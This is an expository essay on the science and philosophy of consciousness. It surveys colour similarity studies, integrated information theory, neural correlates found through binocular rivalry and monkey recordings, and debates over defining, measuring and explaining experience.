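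Even a perfect match between two individuals would not prove that they had the same experiences. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Allen attributes to the researchers the hypothesis that people with the same structure have identical experiences. But the researchers treat a match as necessary for having the same experiences and deny that it is sufficient. They mention that large language models can produce colour maps that align with those of people with typical vision, but they do not conclude that the models see colours.

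It is also uncertain how much the ratings reflect experience in particular. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a related study of children as a new way to investigate their conscious experience. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, reply that models of basic colour signals early in the visual system account well for maps like these. A difference in the ratings could therefore come from the eye or from any later stage of processing.

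They also reanalysed the study's data and found that noise could explain the apparent changes with age. They added random errors to adults' ratings, with the most for simulated three-year-olds and the least for simulated twelve-year-olds. Errors in a rating near the bottom of a four-point scale mostly raise it, so the simulated children seemed to find red and blue more alike than adults did. This undermines the claim about development. The complaint about early signals is less damaging, because a difference that starts in the eye may still change how colours look. Still, it means that ratings alone cannot isolate experience.

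### Starting from a single experience

Similarity maps describe experiences only by comparing them. Integrated information theory starts instead from what a single experience is like in itself. Its supporters list five features that they think every experience must have, which they call axioms:

- It exists for the subject who has it.
- It has parts, with relations between them.
- It is specific, so it is this experience and not another.
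- It is unified, so the left and right halves of what you see belong to one experience.
- It has definite borders, and contains some things and not others.

One way to test a candidate axiom is to try to conceive of an experience without the property it describes. Hendren and colleagues say that if you try to imagine an experience that is not unified, you end up imagining two experiences, each of which is unified. This is a reasonable place to start, but failing to imagine something does not prove it impossible. Critics also call the whole method circular, because it assumes an account of consciousness from the start.

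Supporters then turn each axiom into a requirement on physical systems. They use "physical" to mean able to affect things and be affected by them. So they take a network of neurons in a particular state and work out how each subset affects, and depends on, the others. The full pattern is the network's cause-effect structure, and according to the theory, the experience is identical to a structure of this kind that meets all five requirements.

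The most developed example is the experience of space. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* describes the experience of staring at a large, dark, empty screen. The screen looks extended because the experience contains countless overlapping regions, or "spots". Every spot overlaps itself and partly overlaps others, overlapping spots join to make larger ones, and every spot includes others and lies within others. Neurons connected to their neighbours in a flat grid have a cause-effect structure with the same four relations, but randomly connected neurons do not. Parts of the visual cortex have this grid-like arrangement.

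The account implies that inactive neurons should contribute to the experience of space, provided they are able to fire. It also implies that changing the connections between neighbouring neurons should warp how space feels, even if the neurons' activity stays the same. In computer simulations, networks with and without these connections can fixate a target equally well. According to the theory, only the network with them has the right structure for an experience of space, so two systems could perform the same function but differ in experience.

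Functionalists reject this conclusion, and some think it lies outside science. Cohen and Dennett argued in 2011 that a scientific theory of consciousness must be about functions and access. They could point to experiments in which people glance at a large array of letters and believe they saw all of them, but can report only three or four. On this view, scientists have no grounds for saying that these people experienced more than they could report.

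Ellia and his co-authors call this the fallacy of misplaced objectivity, because it requires the thing explained to be objective as well as the explanation. Reports are useful because people usually have the experiences they report, so someone who treats the report as the whole phenomenon is mistaking the evidence for the thing being studied. Five ovals flashed on the dark screen have ten distances between them, and nobody could report all ten after a brief look. But Ellia and his co-authors argue that you could not see where the ovals were without experiencing the distances, or experience the distances without the space in between.

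It is true that explaining a report does not automatically explain an experience, but the argument about the ovals is less convincing. All ten distances between five positions can be calculated from a list of the positions, so your brain might store the positions and work out a distance only when somebody asks. A defender of the argument would answer that such a list does not feel extended. That may be true, but a functionalist will ask how the defender can tell that the experience contains all those spots rather than only seeming to.

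### Is there more to red than its place on the map?

Some researchers take seriously the idea that a complete map would leave nothing out. Tsuchiya, who worked on the colour-matching experiment, and his collaborators have appealed to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the structure-preserving maps between them. The lemma implies that an object's relations to all the objects in its category determine it up to isomorphism, which roughly means that they determine its structure. If experiences form a category, the relations between red and every other experience might determine what red is like, leaving no further question about how red feels in itself.

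This conclusion goes beyond the theorem. On the square map, red is the colour that lies 7 from yellow and blue and 10 from green. But green also lies 7 from yellow and blue, and 10 from red, so these descriptions identify a colour only if someone has already settled which experience is which. A lopsided map removes this ambiguity, but it does not rule out a creature whose experiences are all unlike ours and arranged in the same way, as the alien's first family of experiences might be.

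The mathematician Newman raised a related problem in 1928. If we describe things only by the pattern of relations among them, almost any collection of the right size will fit the description. Suppose we take four socks and assign the number 9 to one pair, 6 to another and so on. The socks then have the structure of the lopsided colour map. We can exclude them by requiring that the relation be similarity between experiences rather than an arbitrary assignment of numbers, as Lee does by requiring that his structural facts be about experiences, but then we are no longer describing experience in terms of structure alone.

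Lee thinks structure is only part of what an experience is like. A full description would also have to include the qualities, which plausibly explain the structure. On this view, red is closer to orange than to blue because of how the three colours look. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's claim that structure and dynamics cannot fully explain first-person data will probably agree.

Hendren and colleagues think that all quality is structure, but they locate the structure inside each experience. On their view, red seems simple only because introspection cannot take it apart. They propose that researchers work backwards from similarity maps by identifying the neurons responsible for each colour, calculating their cause-effect structures, and checking whether the similarities between these structures match people's ratings. If they did, the structures might explain why red looks more like orange than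 like blue. But scientists know too little about the neurons involved, and the calculations are very demanding, so the hidden structure of red remains a conjecture.

More similarity ratings will not settle this dispute, since all these views are compatible with the same ratings. More ratings could still narrow down what a person's experience might be like. Kawakita and colleagues suggest also comparing experiences across the senses, such as a colour with a musical note, because each added relation leaves fewer ways to rearrange the map without changing the ratings.

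A bat cannot rate its experiences, so we need another method to find even their structure. Lee imagines a creature that we know is conscious and whose physical workings we understand completely. Its experiences might vary along one dimension and have no parts, or vary along ten dimensions and have many parts. Lee argues that the physical facts alone do not entail either possibility. To choose between them, we would need bridging principles that connect the structure of a brain to the structure of experience.

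## How has research gone ahead without a solution?

Most neuroscientists who study consciousness set the hard problem aside. Crick and Koch recommended this in 1990, and in *A framework for consciousness* (2003) they explained that it seemed "fruitless to approach this problem head-on". They wanted to find the neural correlate of consciousness first, and hoped that a causal explanation of it would make the redness of red less puzzling.

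You can recall your grandfather's first name without any idea how your brain found it. So at any moment, Crick and Koch reasoned, some of your brain activity accompanies consciousness and some does not. Researchers can ask how the two differ without knowing why there is any experience at all. Crick and Koch chose to study vision, which works in much the same way in monkeys and humans. They also assumed, more tentatively, that every kind of experience depends on one basic mechanism or a few, in which case understanding sight would give researchers most of what they need to understand pain.

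They initially suspected that the neurons involved in consciousness fire together about 40 times a second, but *Consciousness science* lists this among the popular hypotheses that later evidence has excluded. Other researchers have continued to work on the question, and they have a method for doing so.

### Holding the stimulus fixed

Comparing a person who is looking at a face with a person who is looking at a house reveals little about experience, because the light entering their eyes differs too, and so does nearly everything their brains do with it. The contrastive method avoids this problem:

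1. Find a situation in which the stimulus stays the same but the experience changes.
2. Have the subject signal each change.
3. Record brain activity throughout.
4. Sort the recordings by what the subject experienced at the time.
5. Look for activity that differs between the groups. Activity that stays the same presumably reflects the stimulus.

The best-known situation of this kind is binocular rivalry, which Charles Wheatstone, the inventor of the stereoscope, described in 1838. When each eye gets a different picture, people see one picture for a few seconds, then it breaks up into patches and the other takes over. The pictures themselves never change, and nobody can keep one in view for as long as they like.

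Researchers can also compare trials on which people see a brief stimulus with trials on which they miss it. Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025), in *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, did this with electrodes in the brains of four neurosurgical patients. They showed a picture for 16 milliseconds and then a patterned image that tended to hide it. At one recording site, the neurons responded 45 percent more strongly when the patient saw the picture. Holding the stimulus fixed is harder in this kind of experiment, because a longer gap between the two images makes the first one easier to see.

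### Monkeys with levers

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into human brains, so much of the evidence about single neurons comes from monkeys. Logothetis (1998), in *Single units and conscious vision*, describes experiments in which monkeys pulled levers to signal what they saw. In one, the monkey learned to hold the left lever while it saw a sunburst pattern and the right lever while it saw any other image, such as a person, another monkey or a butterfly, but to let go if the picture was a blend. These ordinary pictures alternated at random with periods of rivalry, and the monkey got juice only after completing a whole run successfully.

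During rivalry, the pictures did not change, so nobody could mark the monkeys' answers right or wrong. But there are good reasons to trust the answers. The monkeys were reliable on the ordinary pictures and the blends. In rivalry, the time each picture dominated followed the same statistical distribution as in humans, and blurring a picture made it dominate less in both species. A monkey pulling levers at random would be unlikely to produce these patterns.

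One neuron in the temporal lobe fired strongly when the monkey saw a face in profile and only slightly when it saw the sunburst. During rivalry, with both pictures in front of the monkey the whole time, this neuron became active only when the monkey reported the face. Neurons like this were much more common in some areas than in others:

| Part of the visual system | Neurons whose activity changed with the reported picture |
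|---|---|
| V1 (primary visual cortex) and V2, the earliest areas | About 20% |
| V4 and MT, intermediate areas | About 40% |
| Inferior temporal cortex and a neighbouring area, where neurons respond to whole objects and faces | About 90% |

Most neurons in the early visual areas kept responding to a picture that the monkey apparently could not see. Experiments on people fit this result. After someone stares at tilted lines, vertical lines seem to tilt the other way. Logothetis cites evidence that this after-effect is just as strong when rivalry hides the tilted lines for part of the time, so the brain must still be analysing them while they are invisible.

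Chalmers takes the monkey experiments to suggest that inferior temporal cortex is a better candidate than V1 for the neural correlate of visual experience. Brain scans make this less clear. According to *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network that predicts alternation rate* (2019), scanner signals in human V1 rise and fall with the picture people see, and researchers still disagree about where in the brain the alternation takes place. The two methods may measure different things. Scanners track blood flow, which probably depends more on the signals arriving in an area than on the signals its neurons send out, so the scans might reflect feedback to V1 from later areas.

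### Correlates, prerequisites and consequences

The word "smallest" is essential to the definition of a neural correlate because without it the whole brain would qualify, which would tell us nothing new. Chalmers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018), defines a correlate more exactly as a minimal neural system whose states map onto states of consciousness, where each neural state is sufficient for the corresponding experience under certain background conditions.

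The background conditions, such as a supply of oxygen and the arousal system in the brainstem, are prerequisites of experience. They are as necessary for experiencing a sunburst as for experiencing a face. In 1990, Crick and Koch compared treating the arousal system as the seat of consciousness to thinking that the electrical supply is the characteristic part of a television set.

Brain activity that accompanies an experience may also come from the experience's consequences. In the rivalry experiments, a monkey that sees the face decides what to do and pulls a lever, and some neurons may change their activity only because of the decision or the movement. This is a serious worry. In an earlier brain-imaging study, many of the changes in people's frontal lobes disappeared when they no longer had to report what they saw.

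Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, used eye movements instead of levers. They put a small spot in a different place on each of the two rival pictures. An animal that sees only the face will also see only the face's spot, so its eye movements show which picture it is seeing. When six people did the task and also pressed buttons to report what they saw, their eye movements matched their reports 93 percent of the time on average.

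The two monkeys had learned to follow spots but never to report what they saw. Yet the activity of 57 percent of the face-selective neurons in one part of inferior temporal cortex, and 73 percent in another, tracked the picture the monkey was seeing. The earlier result is therefore unlikely to have been only an effect of reporting. But removing the report does not remove every consequence of seeing a face, because the monkey may still recognise the face or react to it in some other way.

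Hesse and Tsao also found that they could identify the hidden picture from the activity of the same neurons. Logothetis had averaged over many trials, which made it hard to tell whether a neuron followed the visible picture perfectly or responded partly to both. If Hesse and Tsao are right, the correlate in this area is a pattern across many neurons, and no special group of neurons simply mirrors what the animal sees.

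Timing can sometimes help distinguish a correlate from its consequences. When Vanhoyland and colleagues studied rivalry in their patients, activity in an area that responds to shapes and objects began to indicate the new picture about 1.5 seconds before the patients reported a change. Activity that early is probably not a result of the report. It could be part of the new experience, if the patients took a while to decide that the change was complete, or part of a build-up that leads to the experience.

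### One correlate and three philosophies

Suppose further experiments confirm that a certain pattern of activity in inferior temporal cortex is the neural correlate of a monkey's experience of a face. A dualist can accept this and will say that a law of nature makes the experience occur whenever the pattern does.

An identity theorist, who thinks experiences are brain states, will say the pattern is the experience. A panpsychist will say the pattern unites the very simple experiences of matter in the monkey's brain into the experience of a face. All three expect the same lever pulls and recordings, so the experiment gives none of them a reason to change their view.

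This neutrality is why Chalmers thinks the science can go ahead without an accepted solution to the mind-body problem. But it also means that more results of the same kind will never settle what underlies the correlations. Testing more monkeys would not help decide between dualism, the identity theory and panpsychism.

The experiments also leave open whether any part of the monkey's brain has experiences of its own. A panpsychist might think the activity in V1 involves some experience that is not the monkey's. Lever presses cannot rule this out, because they show only what the monkey as a whole can signal.

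The method still requires some assumptions. Chalmers points out that Logothetis had to assume that monkeys are conscious, and that they consciously see whatever visual information they can use to control their voluntary actions. The second assumption treats access as a sign of experience, and anyone persuaded by Block's distinction between the two might want an argument for it. Most people find both assumptions reasonable for monkeys, but Chalmers thinks it would be very difficult to draw conclusions about consciousness from experiments on insects.

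### Making more of a correlation

Chalmers hopes that scattered correlations will eventually lead to bridging principles. Researchers would first look for rules covering one kind of experience, such as one relating the details of what someone sees to the details of activity in their visual system. They would then look for simpler rules that cover more kinds of experience and more species, ideally every conscious being. With such rules, they could predict features of a creature's experience from its nervous system.

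Researchers can already make predictions on a small scale. Hesse and Tsao used the activity of neurons in a single trial of rivalry to tell which picture the monkey was seeing, with an average accuracy of 78 percent. But they relied on a statistical classifier fitted to a particular set of neurons. A bridging principle would have to identify what about the activity makes it accompany seeing a face, in terms that also applied to other brains.

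Chalmers does not expect anyone to explain the most basic principles. He thinks scientists would have to accept them as fundamental, as physicists accept certain laws. Physicalists usually find this extravagant. They argue that if an experience and a brain process always occur together, the simplest explanation is that they are the same thing. Suppose a newspaper's anonymous columnist stops writing whenever a certain reporter goes on holiday, and catches a cold whenever the reporter does. It is much simpler to suppose that the reporter writes the column than that two people lead coordinated lives. Identifying the experience with the brain process would likewise explain the correlation without additional laws.

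This is a good argument, but simplicity favours a theory only if it accounts for the same facts as its rivals. Dualists will deny that physicalism does, because they think it leaves out how the experience feels. The argument also gives no reason to identify the experience with one brain process rather than another. In a monkey, the firing of certain neurons, the job those neurons do and the feedback they receive may always occur together, and identifying the experience with any one of them would be equally simple. But the choice would affect whether we attribute the experience to a creature with a different kind of brain, such as Levine's aliens, who have valves that play the role of our C-fibres.

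Experiments can still rule out some claims that an experience is identical to a certain kind of brain activity. If the two are identical, neither can occur without the other, so a single clear case of the activity without the experience would refute the claim, however strongly they were otherwise correlated.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who co-wrote *Consciousness science*, goes beyond correlation in a different way. He tries to explain the properties of experience one by one, in terms of processes in the brain and body. He calls this the "real problem", in contrast to the hard problem. He often starts from predictive processing, a general theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals do not fit. Seth thinks our experience is the brain's best guess about those causes.

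While waiting for a friend at a station, you might briefly see a stranger's face as your friend's. A neural correlate of this experience would be the brain activity that went with it. Predictive processing might also explain why you had the experience. On this theory, your brain was expecting your friend's face and had not yet corrected its guess. Seth and others hope to explain the feeling of an emotion in a similar way, through the brain's guesses about the state of the body.

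If these explanations work, they are more informative than a list of correlations. However, according to *Consciousness science*, the evidence that the brain uses prediction errors in this way is mixed, and the core ideas of predictive processing do not specify which processing is conscious. A brain could presumably make the same guess about the face at the station without experiencing anything. So the theory might explain why an experience has the content it has without explaining why there was an experience at all.

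### The comparison with life and heredity

Seth hopes that the hard problem will fade as these explanations accumulate, and he compares it to the problem of life. Vitalists believed that living things could not be purely physical. Biologists gradually explained metabolism, reproduction, growth and other functions, and few people now think there is a further question about what makes living things alive.

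Heredity is a slightly different case because scientists answered the original question, which was how parents pass traits to their offspring. The structure of DNA suggested how a molecule could be copied. Crick and Koch also use DNA as an example of how a rough framework can guide research before the details are known. The double helix gave biologists the right general idea of how genes work, but nobody could have predicted from it that many genes contain stretches that do not code for proteins.

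Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), argues that comparisons with vitalism fail. He says the vitalists always asked how a mere physical system could perform such complicated functions, so explaining the functions was enough to answer them. The same kind of explanation would not be enough for experience, because experience is not a function, or at least does not seem to be one.

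He says much the same about heat and light. Physicists explained how heat spreads and makes metals expand without explaining the sensation of warmth, which they could reasonably leave to a later theory of consciousness. A theory of consciousness cannot put off explaining experience in the same way.

Dennett answers that when he examines his own mind, he finds only reactions and abilities, and that nothing is left if you subtract the functions. Chalmers, borrowing from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg, replies that if you take away a colour's hue, perhaps nothing worth calling a colour is left, but a colour also has brightness and saturation. Similarly, experience might be impossible without certain functions and still be more than those functions.

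Chalmers's reply shows that the history of biology does not prove that the hard problem will disappear. But the reply relies on the claim that experience is not a function, which Dennett rejects, so it does not prove that the problem will remain. The comparison with biology is more useful as a guide to what researchers can study first. Biologists did not have to refute vitalism before studying metabolism, and what they learned was true whether or not the vitalists were right. Logothetis's results likewise do not depend on whether Chalmers or Dennett is right.

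### What researchers want now

The search for correlates has been slower than its founders hoped. According to Information Philosopher's *Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, Koch bet Chalmers in about 1998 that researchers would find the neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years, and he admitted in June 2023 that he had lost. Researchers do know some basic facts, for instance that the cortex and thalamus are heavily involved in human consciousness, while the cerebellum, which has many more neurons, is not.

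In 2025, *Consciousness science* described a field in "uneasy stasis" that was moving from collecting correlates of consciousness to testing the predictions of theories. It recommended more attention to what experiences are like, and said a key goal was to develop a test that could show which patients, animals or machines are conscious. Some work from 2026 is more ambitious. Hendren and colleagues plan to explain colour qualities by causal structure, and Signorelli and colleagues are looking for explanations that do not rely on mechanisms.

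*Consciousness science* also calls for more experiments that intervene in the brain. In one current project, researchers use light to switch off neurons in the visual cortex of mice and compare the effect with that of neurons that are inactive but still able to fire. The comparison tests what integrated information theory implies about such neurons.

Interventions can reveal things that recordings cannot. If some activity is only a consequence of an experience, preventing it should leave the experience intact. If the experience does survive, it is less certain that the activity was only a consequence, because the brain has a good deal of redundancy and another area might have taken over from the experience's usual correlate. If switching off a group of neurons abolishes an experience, their activity may have been causing the experience or may have been the experience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia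 of Philosophy points out.

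## Does every model of mind and body presuppose an account of consciousness?

Logothetis could learn about experience from his monkeys' lever pulls only because he already assumed that monkeys have experiences and that the pulls tracked them. Some philosophers suspect that the whole field relies on assumptions like these. If every model of mind and body presupposes an account of consciousness, then we cannot use experiments to determine which account is right, and we have to settle the philosophy first.

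The suspicion that every model of mind and body presupposes an account of consciousness combines several complaints that need different answers. People may be worried about how researchers define, measure, or explain consciousness, or about the fact that they are conscious themselves.

### Defining consciousness without a theory

Researchers seem to need to say what consciousness is before they study it, to avoid the mistake of the Florentine experimenters, who had one word for heat and temperature and did not know what they were measuring. But any informative definition seems to prejudge the mind-body problem. Defining consciousness as information available for report assumes functionalism before anyone runs an experiment, and defining it as private and non-physical rules out physicalism.

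The illusionist philosopher Keith Frankish presents believers in phenomenal consciousness with a similar dilemma. If their concept includes dubious claims, such as that experiences are non-physical or that nobody can be wrong about their own, then probably nothing fits it. If they remove these claims, the concept may end up meaning only that people tend to judge that they have experiences.

In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel tries to avoid both outcomes. He agrees that the usual kinds of definition fail. Consciousness does not seem to break down into simpler concepts, researchers disagree about its causal role, and synonyms such as "qualia" lead back to the dilemma. So he defines it by example, as you might explain "furniture" by saying it includes tables, chairs and lamps, but not doors, sinks or vacuum cleaners.

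His positive examples include the look of the text in front of you, the coloured patterns you see when you press on your closed eyes, a tune in your head, the fear you feel after nearly crashing a car, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of your fingernails, the release of growth hormone, your readiness to answer "twenty-four" before anyone asks for six times four, and a picture shown for a few milliseconds before a masking image hides it. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious thing that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. The definition does not require experiences to be private, simple or non-physical.

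A definition by example works only if the audience will settle on the intended category. When Schwitzgebel draws rectangles in blue ink for his eight-year-old daughter, she could in principle think that rectangles must be blue, but children rarely make that mistake. The examples must also have something important in common. If sights, fears and dreams turned out not to, the definition would pick out nothing.

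A more serious difficulty is that the examples fit access nearly as well as they fit experience. People can report all the positive examples, and most of the negative ones are things they cannot report or were not thinking about. Schwitzgebel tells his readers not to be too clever, and to choose the feature that "kind of smacks you in the face". He also requires that the concept let us wonder, at least briefly, about unclear cases, such as whether snails have experiences or whether we constantly feel our feet in our shoes. If "consciousness" just meant access, we could not wonder whether we heard the pneumatic drill before we noticed it at noon.

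This seems enough to identify the subject, but it gives researchers no way to decide the unclear cases. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) accepts this and says that the main scientific challenge is to develop good methods of study, not to define consciousness. The Florentines' experience supports this view. They had plenty of examples of hot things, and their own conflicting measurements were a clue that they were dealing with two quantities.

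### Measuring experience through its effects

A thermometer tells you about your bath because the heat of the water causes the reading. If a report tells a scientist about your pain in the same way, then the pain must have caused the report. Gamez (2014), in *The measurement of consciousness*, explains why this is awkward for anyone who hopes to stay neutral about the mind-body problem:

1. Researchers can measure experience only through reports. These include speech, button presses and any other behaviour that people interpret as a sign of experience.
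2. Reports are physical events, such as vibrations in the air or movements of a finger.
3. Experience causes reports.
4. The physical world is causally closed, which means that physical events have only physical causes.
5. So experience must be physical.

Functionalists, unlike dualists, can accept the conclusion, since a function that neurons carry out can affect speech. Researchers seem to need to adopt physicalism or functionalism before the first experiment, although the search for correlates was attractive partly because it did not require that commitment.

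Gamez makes premise 4 precise by treating causation as the exchange of a conserved quantity, such as energy, momentum or electric charge. When a car knocks down a tree, the car's motion causes the fall by transferring momentum to the tree. The engine's temperature does not cause the fall, even though the engine reaches the tree at the same moment. By this standard, an experience could cause a report only by passing something like energy or charge to the neurons that control speech, and physicists would then have to count the experience as physical.

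Gamez avoids the conclusion by giving up premise 3. A measurement can be informative without being an effect of the thing measured. A falling barometer indicates that a storm is likely, though the storm does not cause the reading. Similarly, reports are informative about experience as long as the two vary together. Gamez proposes that some brain process always accompanies the experience and causes the report.

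He does not claim to prove any of this. Instead, he wants scientists to state their assumptions openly and treat their results as true given those assumptions. The main ones, and some possibilities they exclude, are as follows:

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Normal adult human brains are conscious at least some of the time. | Other people behaving normally but having no experiences |
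| The laws of nature give physically identical brains identical experiences. | Two people in exactly the same brain state seeing different colours |
| During an experiment, reports vary with experience. | Experiences with no connection to what people say or do |
| During an experiment, people could report all their experiences. | Hidden experiences, including those panpsychists attribute to apparently unconscious parts of the brain |
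| The physical world is causally closed. | A non-physical mind that makes neurons fire |
| The correlates of an experience cause the reports of it. | Identifying experience with something that cannot affect speech or movement |

Under the last assumption, a global workspace is a suitable candidate for what experience is, because neurons that broadcast information can make other neurons fire and so lead to speech. A pattern of blood flow in a brain scan is not suitable, even if it perfectly predicts what people experience, because it peaks several seconds after the neurons fire and may come after the report. Gamez also has doubts about integrated information theory, since it is unclear how a high level of integration within one brain area could cause anyone to say anything.

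The same assumption could turn out to be false. Benjamin Libet's controversial experiments suggested that people become aware of deciding to move only after their brains have started preparing the movement. If the brain likewise started preparing a report before the correlate of the experience appeared, the correlate could not have caused the report. Gamez says that if researchers cannot find correlates with the right timing, they should reject his framework.

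Most of the other assumptions cannot be tested in this way, because researchers must make them before they can test anything. In a book chapter also called *The Measurement of Consciousness*, Gamez compares the human brain to the platinum-iridium bar that once defined the metre. Nobody could check the bar's length, because it was one metre long by definition. He also prints a thirteen-line program that answers "Yes" when asked whether it is conscious, and gives much the same answer when asked whether it is a kitten. Its answers are not evidence of consciousness, because reports count as evidence only if they come from something we already take to be conscious.

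The comparison with the metre goes too far, since a committee can make a bar one metre long by definition but cannot make anything conscious that way. Still, few would dispute the assumption that adult humans are conscious. The assumption that people could report all their experiences is much more contentious. It excludes panpsychism, as Gamez points out, and also experience without access, which many researchers want to investigate. He limits the assumption to experiments and allows that people may have inaccessible experiences elsewhere, but if they do, they presumably have them during experiments too.

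Neutrality also limits what dualists can claim. Gamez says that his framework is compatible with dualism, but a dualist who accepts it must say that your pain plays no part in causing you to say that it hurts, because the corresponding brain process is the whole cause. Some dualists are willing to say this, and others would see it as a good reason to reject causal closure.

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, think scientists should reject causal closure too, because it is unscientific. Every experimental result ends up stored in something physical. Two hard disks, for example, can hold different data only if their surfaces are magnetised differently. A theory of consciousness that respects closure changes nothing in what natural science says about physical events, including the magnetisation of a disk. So any two such theories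 allow exactly the same data in every possible experiment, and no experiment can favour either. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) contains a similar argument that it makes no sense to study consciousness scientifically while postulating closure.

This argument proves less than it seems to. Kleiner and Hartmann count a theory as respecting closure only if it agrees with natural science about every physical event, including events nobody has observed yet. But a neuroscientist can accept closure and still be wrong about what brains do. Suppose one theorist thinks seeing a face goes with activity at the front of the brain, and another thinks it goes with activity at the back. If both assume that reports vary with experience, they will expect different recordings when someone reports seeing a face, and the recordings could show that one of them is wrong. The argument does apply to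 people who agree about all the recordings and reports, such as a dualist and an identity theorist who accept the same neural correlate.

### Explaining experience by starting from it

Theories that begin with experience face a different charge of circularity. Supporters of integrated information theory derive a physical description from their axioms about experience, then use that description to explain experience. The features they find in consciousness may therefore be only the ones they assumed at the start.

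Negro replies in *Can the Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness from Consciousness Itself?* that some circles of this kind are harmless. If you find a footprint outside your window, you may infer that a burglar has been there. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for the burglar. Philosophers call such explanations self-evidencing, and people rely on them all the time.

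The circle becomes vicious if someone doubts that the mark is a footprint and you answer that it must be, because a burglar was there. Supporters of integrated information theory could make the same mistake. One of the theory's axioms is that every experience is unified. The philosopher Tim Bayne doubts this because some patients with associative agnosia, a disorder of object recognition, seem to have experiences that are not fully unified. A supporter who replied that these experiences must be unified, because the patients' brains have an integrated cause-effect structure, would be using the theory to protect its own evidence. Negro thinks supporters can avoid this by defending the axiom from experience alone.

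Other theorists could make the same mistake. Someone might offer the unnoticed drill as an example of experience without broadcasting. If a global workspace theorist replied that you can't have heard the drill because your brain had not yet broadcast the sound, they would be assuming their theory in order to dismiss a proposed counterexample to it.

Negro's defence is limited, because an explanation can be harmlessly circular and still be wrong. For example, a repairperson might have left the footprint on the way to the roof. That explanation is also self-evidencing, so you need other information to choose between the two explanations, such as the local crime rate and whether anyone had arranged repairs.

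Negro shows that the axiom of unity also has more than one possible explanation. In integrated information theory, experience is unified because its physical basis has a cause-effect structure that does not reduce to those of separate parts. Another possible explanation, which resembles global workspace theory, is that information contributes to consciousness only when the brain broadcasts it to a global module that binds it together.

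Supporters might exclude this rival on metaphysical grounds, since they seem to believe that the only fundamental properties are causal powers, which the rival does not mention. However, one could probably redescribe broadcasting in causal terms, and supporters would then need to argue that theirs is the right level of description. Negro also invents a third explanation that fits the metaphysics, on which a mechanism contributes to consciousness if its cause-effect structure fuses the powers of its constituents. He concludes that the theory's circle is acceptable but that nobody has shown it to be successful, because supporters have not given enough background knowledge to rule out the alternatives.

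Negro grants the axioms for the sake of argument, but they may be the weakest part. Introspection can sample only the experiences it reaches. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel says that concluding from introspection that all experiences are knowable is like visiting a masonic lodge and concluding that everyone is a freemason. People might quickly forget disunified experiences, if there are any, or introspecting might unify them.

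People also disagree about what they find when they introspect. Some researchers in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries reported that they saw nearly every object double, the way you see a finger held close to your nose. Schwitzgebel finds this very hard to believe of his own experience, but most of his graduate students came to accept the claim after reading the literature. Even if everyone agreed about human experience, that agreement would not show that a snail's experiences must have the same features.

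The complaint that the theory finds only what its supporters put into it is partly right. The bigger problem is that they assume certain features belong to every possible experience and choose one of several physical explanations of those features, though their own experiences justify neither step.

### Can conscious scientists study consciousness?

Even a scientist who solved all these problems would be conscious while doing so. Erwin Schrödinger, a founder of quantum mechanics, thought scientists had overlooked this because of a simplification he called the "principle of objectivation". In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *How to Make the Study of Consciousness Scientifically Tractable*, he says they "exclude the Subject of Cognizance from the domain of nature". They then describe the world as if they were onlookers who did not belong to it. If Schrödinger is right, they cannot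 find the onlooker in their description because they left it out from the start.

The philosopher of science Michel Bitbol argues that anything can be an object of study only for someone who is conscious, so consciousness is not just another object for scientists to describe. The physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson call the neglect of experience the "blind spot" of science. In their view, scientists abstract a picture of the world from experience, then treat that picture as more real than the experience. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* traces a similar idea to the philosopher Edmund Husserl, for whom objective facts are roughly what people agree on once they leave out what is particular to each point of view.

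The philosopher Robert Hanna draws a much more drastic conclusion. Hanna, in *The Psychocentric Predicament*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who tries to explain consciousness must use their own consciousness, for example to read and understand papers about the brain.
2. This capacity is neither physical nor mechanical, because it allows us to grasp necessary truths of logic and mathematics, and functions that no computer could compute.
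3. A reductive science of consciousness, such as a physicalist or computational one, denies that there is any such non-physical capacity.
4. So every reductive science of consciousness relies on something it denies, and refutes itself.

Hanna calls such sciences "hard" and concludes that contemporary cognitive neuroscience is pseudoscience. He allows for a "soft" science that takes consciousness as a basic datum and combines psychology and neuroscience with descriptions of experience and philosophical argument.

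Premise 1 is plausible, but it does not count against the neuroscientists' view. Most of them agree that they are conscious and think that consciousness is physical. To refute them, Hanna needs premise 2, which they dispute. His support for it is not strong. A mathematician who proves that no computer could compute a certain function need not compute it herself, and the fact that a truth is necessary does not imply that only a non-physical being could know it.

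Without premise 2, all that remains is that researchers must use consciousness to study it. This is no more of an obstacle than similar circularity is in other fields. Biologists use their eyes to examine the retina, and psychologists must reason to study mistakes in reasoning. Reasoning is the closer comparison, since a blind scientist could study vision but nobody could study reasoning without using it. Hanna himself accepts that explanations of human rationality have to use rationality, and he calls this circle virtuous.

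Velmans (2007) offers a different reply in *An Epistemology for the Study of Consciousness*. Suppose a subject looks at a light and reports what she sees, while an experimenter observes the light and her brain. People usually say that the experimenter makes objective observations and the subject has subjective experiences. But the two could swap roles just by turning their heads, so that he attends only to the light and she observes the light and his brain. The light would look the same to him as before, so it would be absurd to say that his objective observation had become a subjective experience merely because he was now the subject.

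Velmans concludes that every scientific observation is somebody's experience, and that observations become objective when different observers can have similar experiences and agree about them. If he is right, scientists who excluded experience would have no data left. His view answers Schrödinger fairly well, since it includes the onlooker without giving up objectivity.

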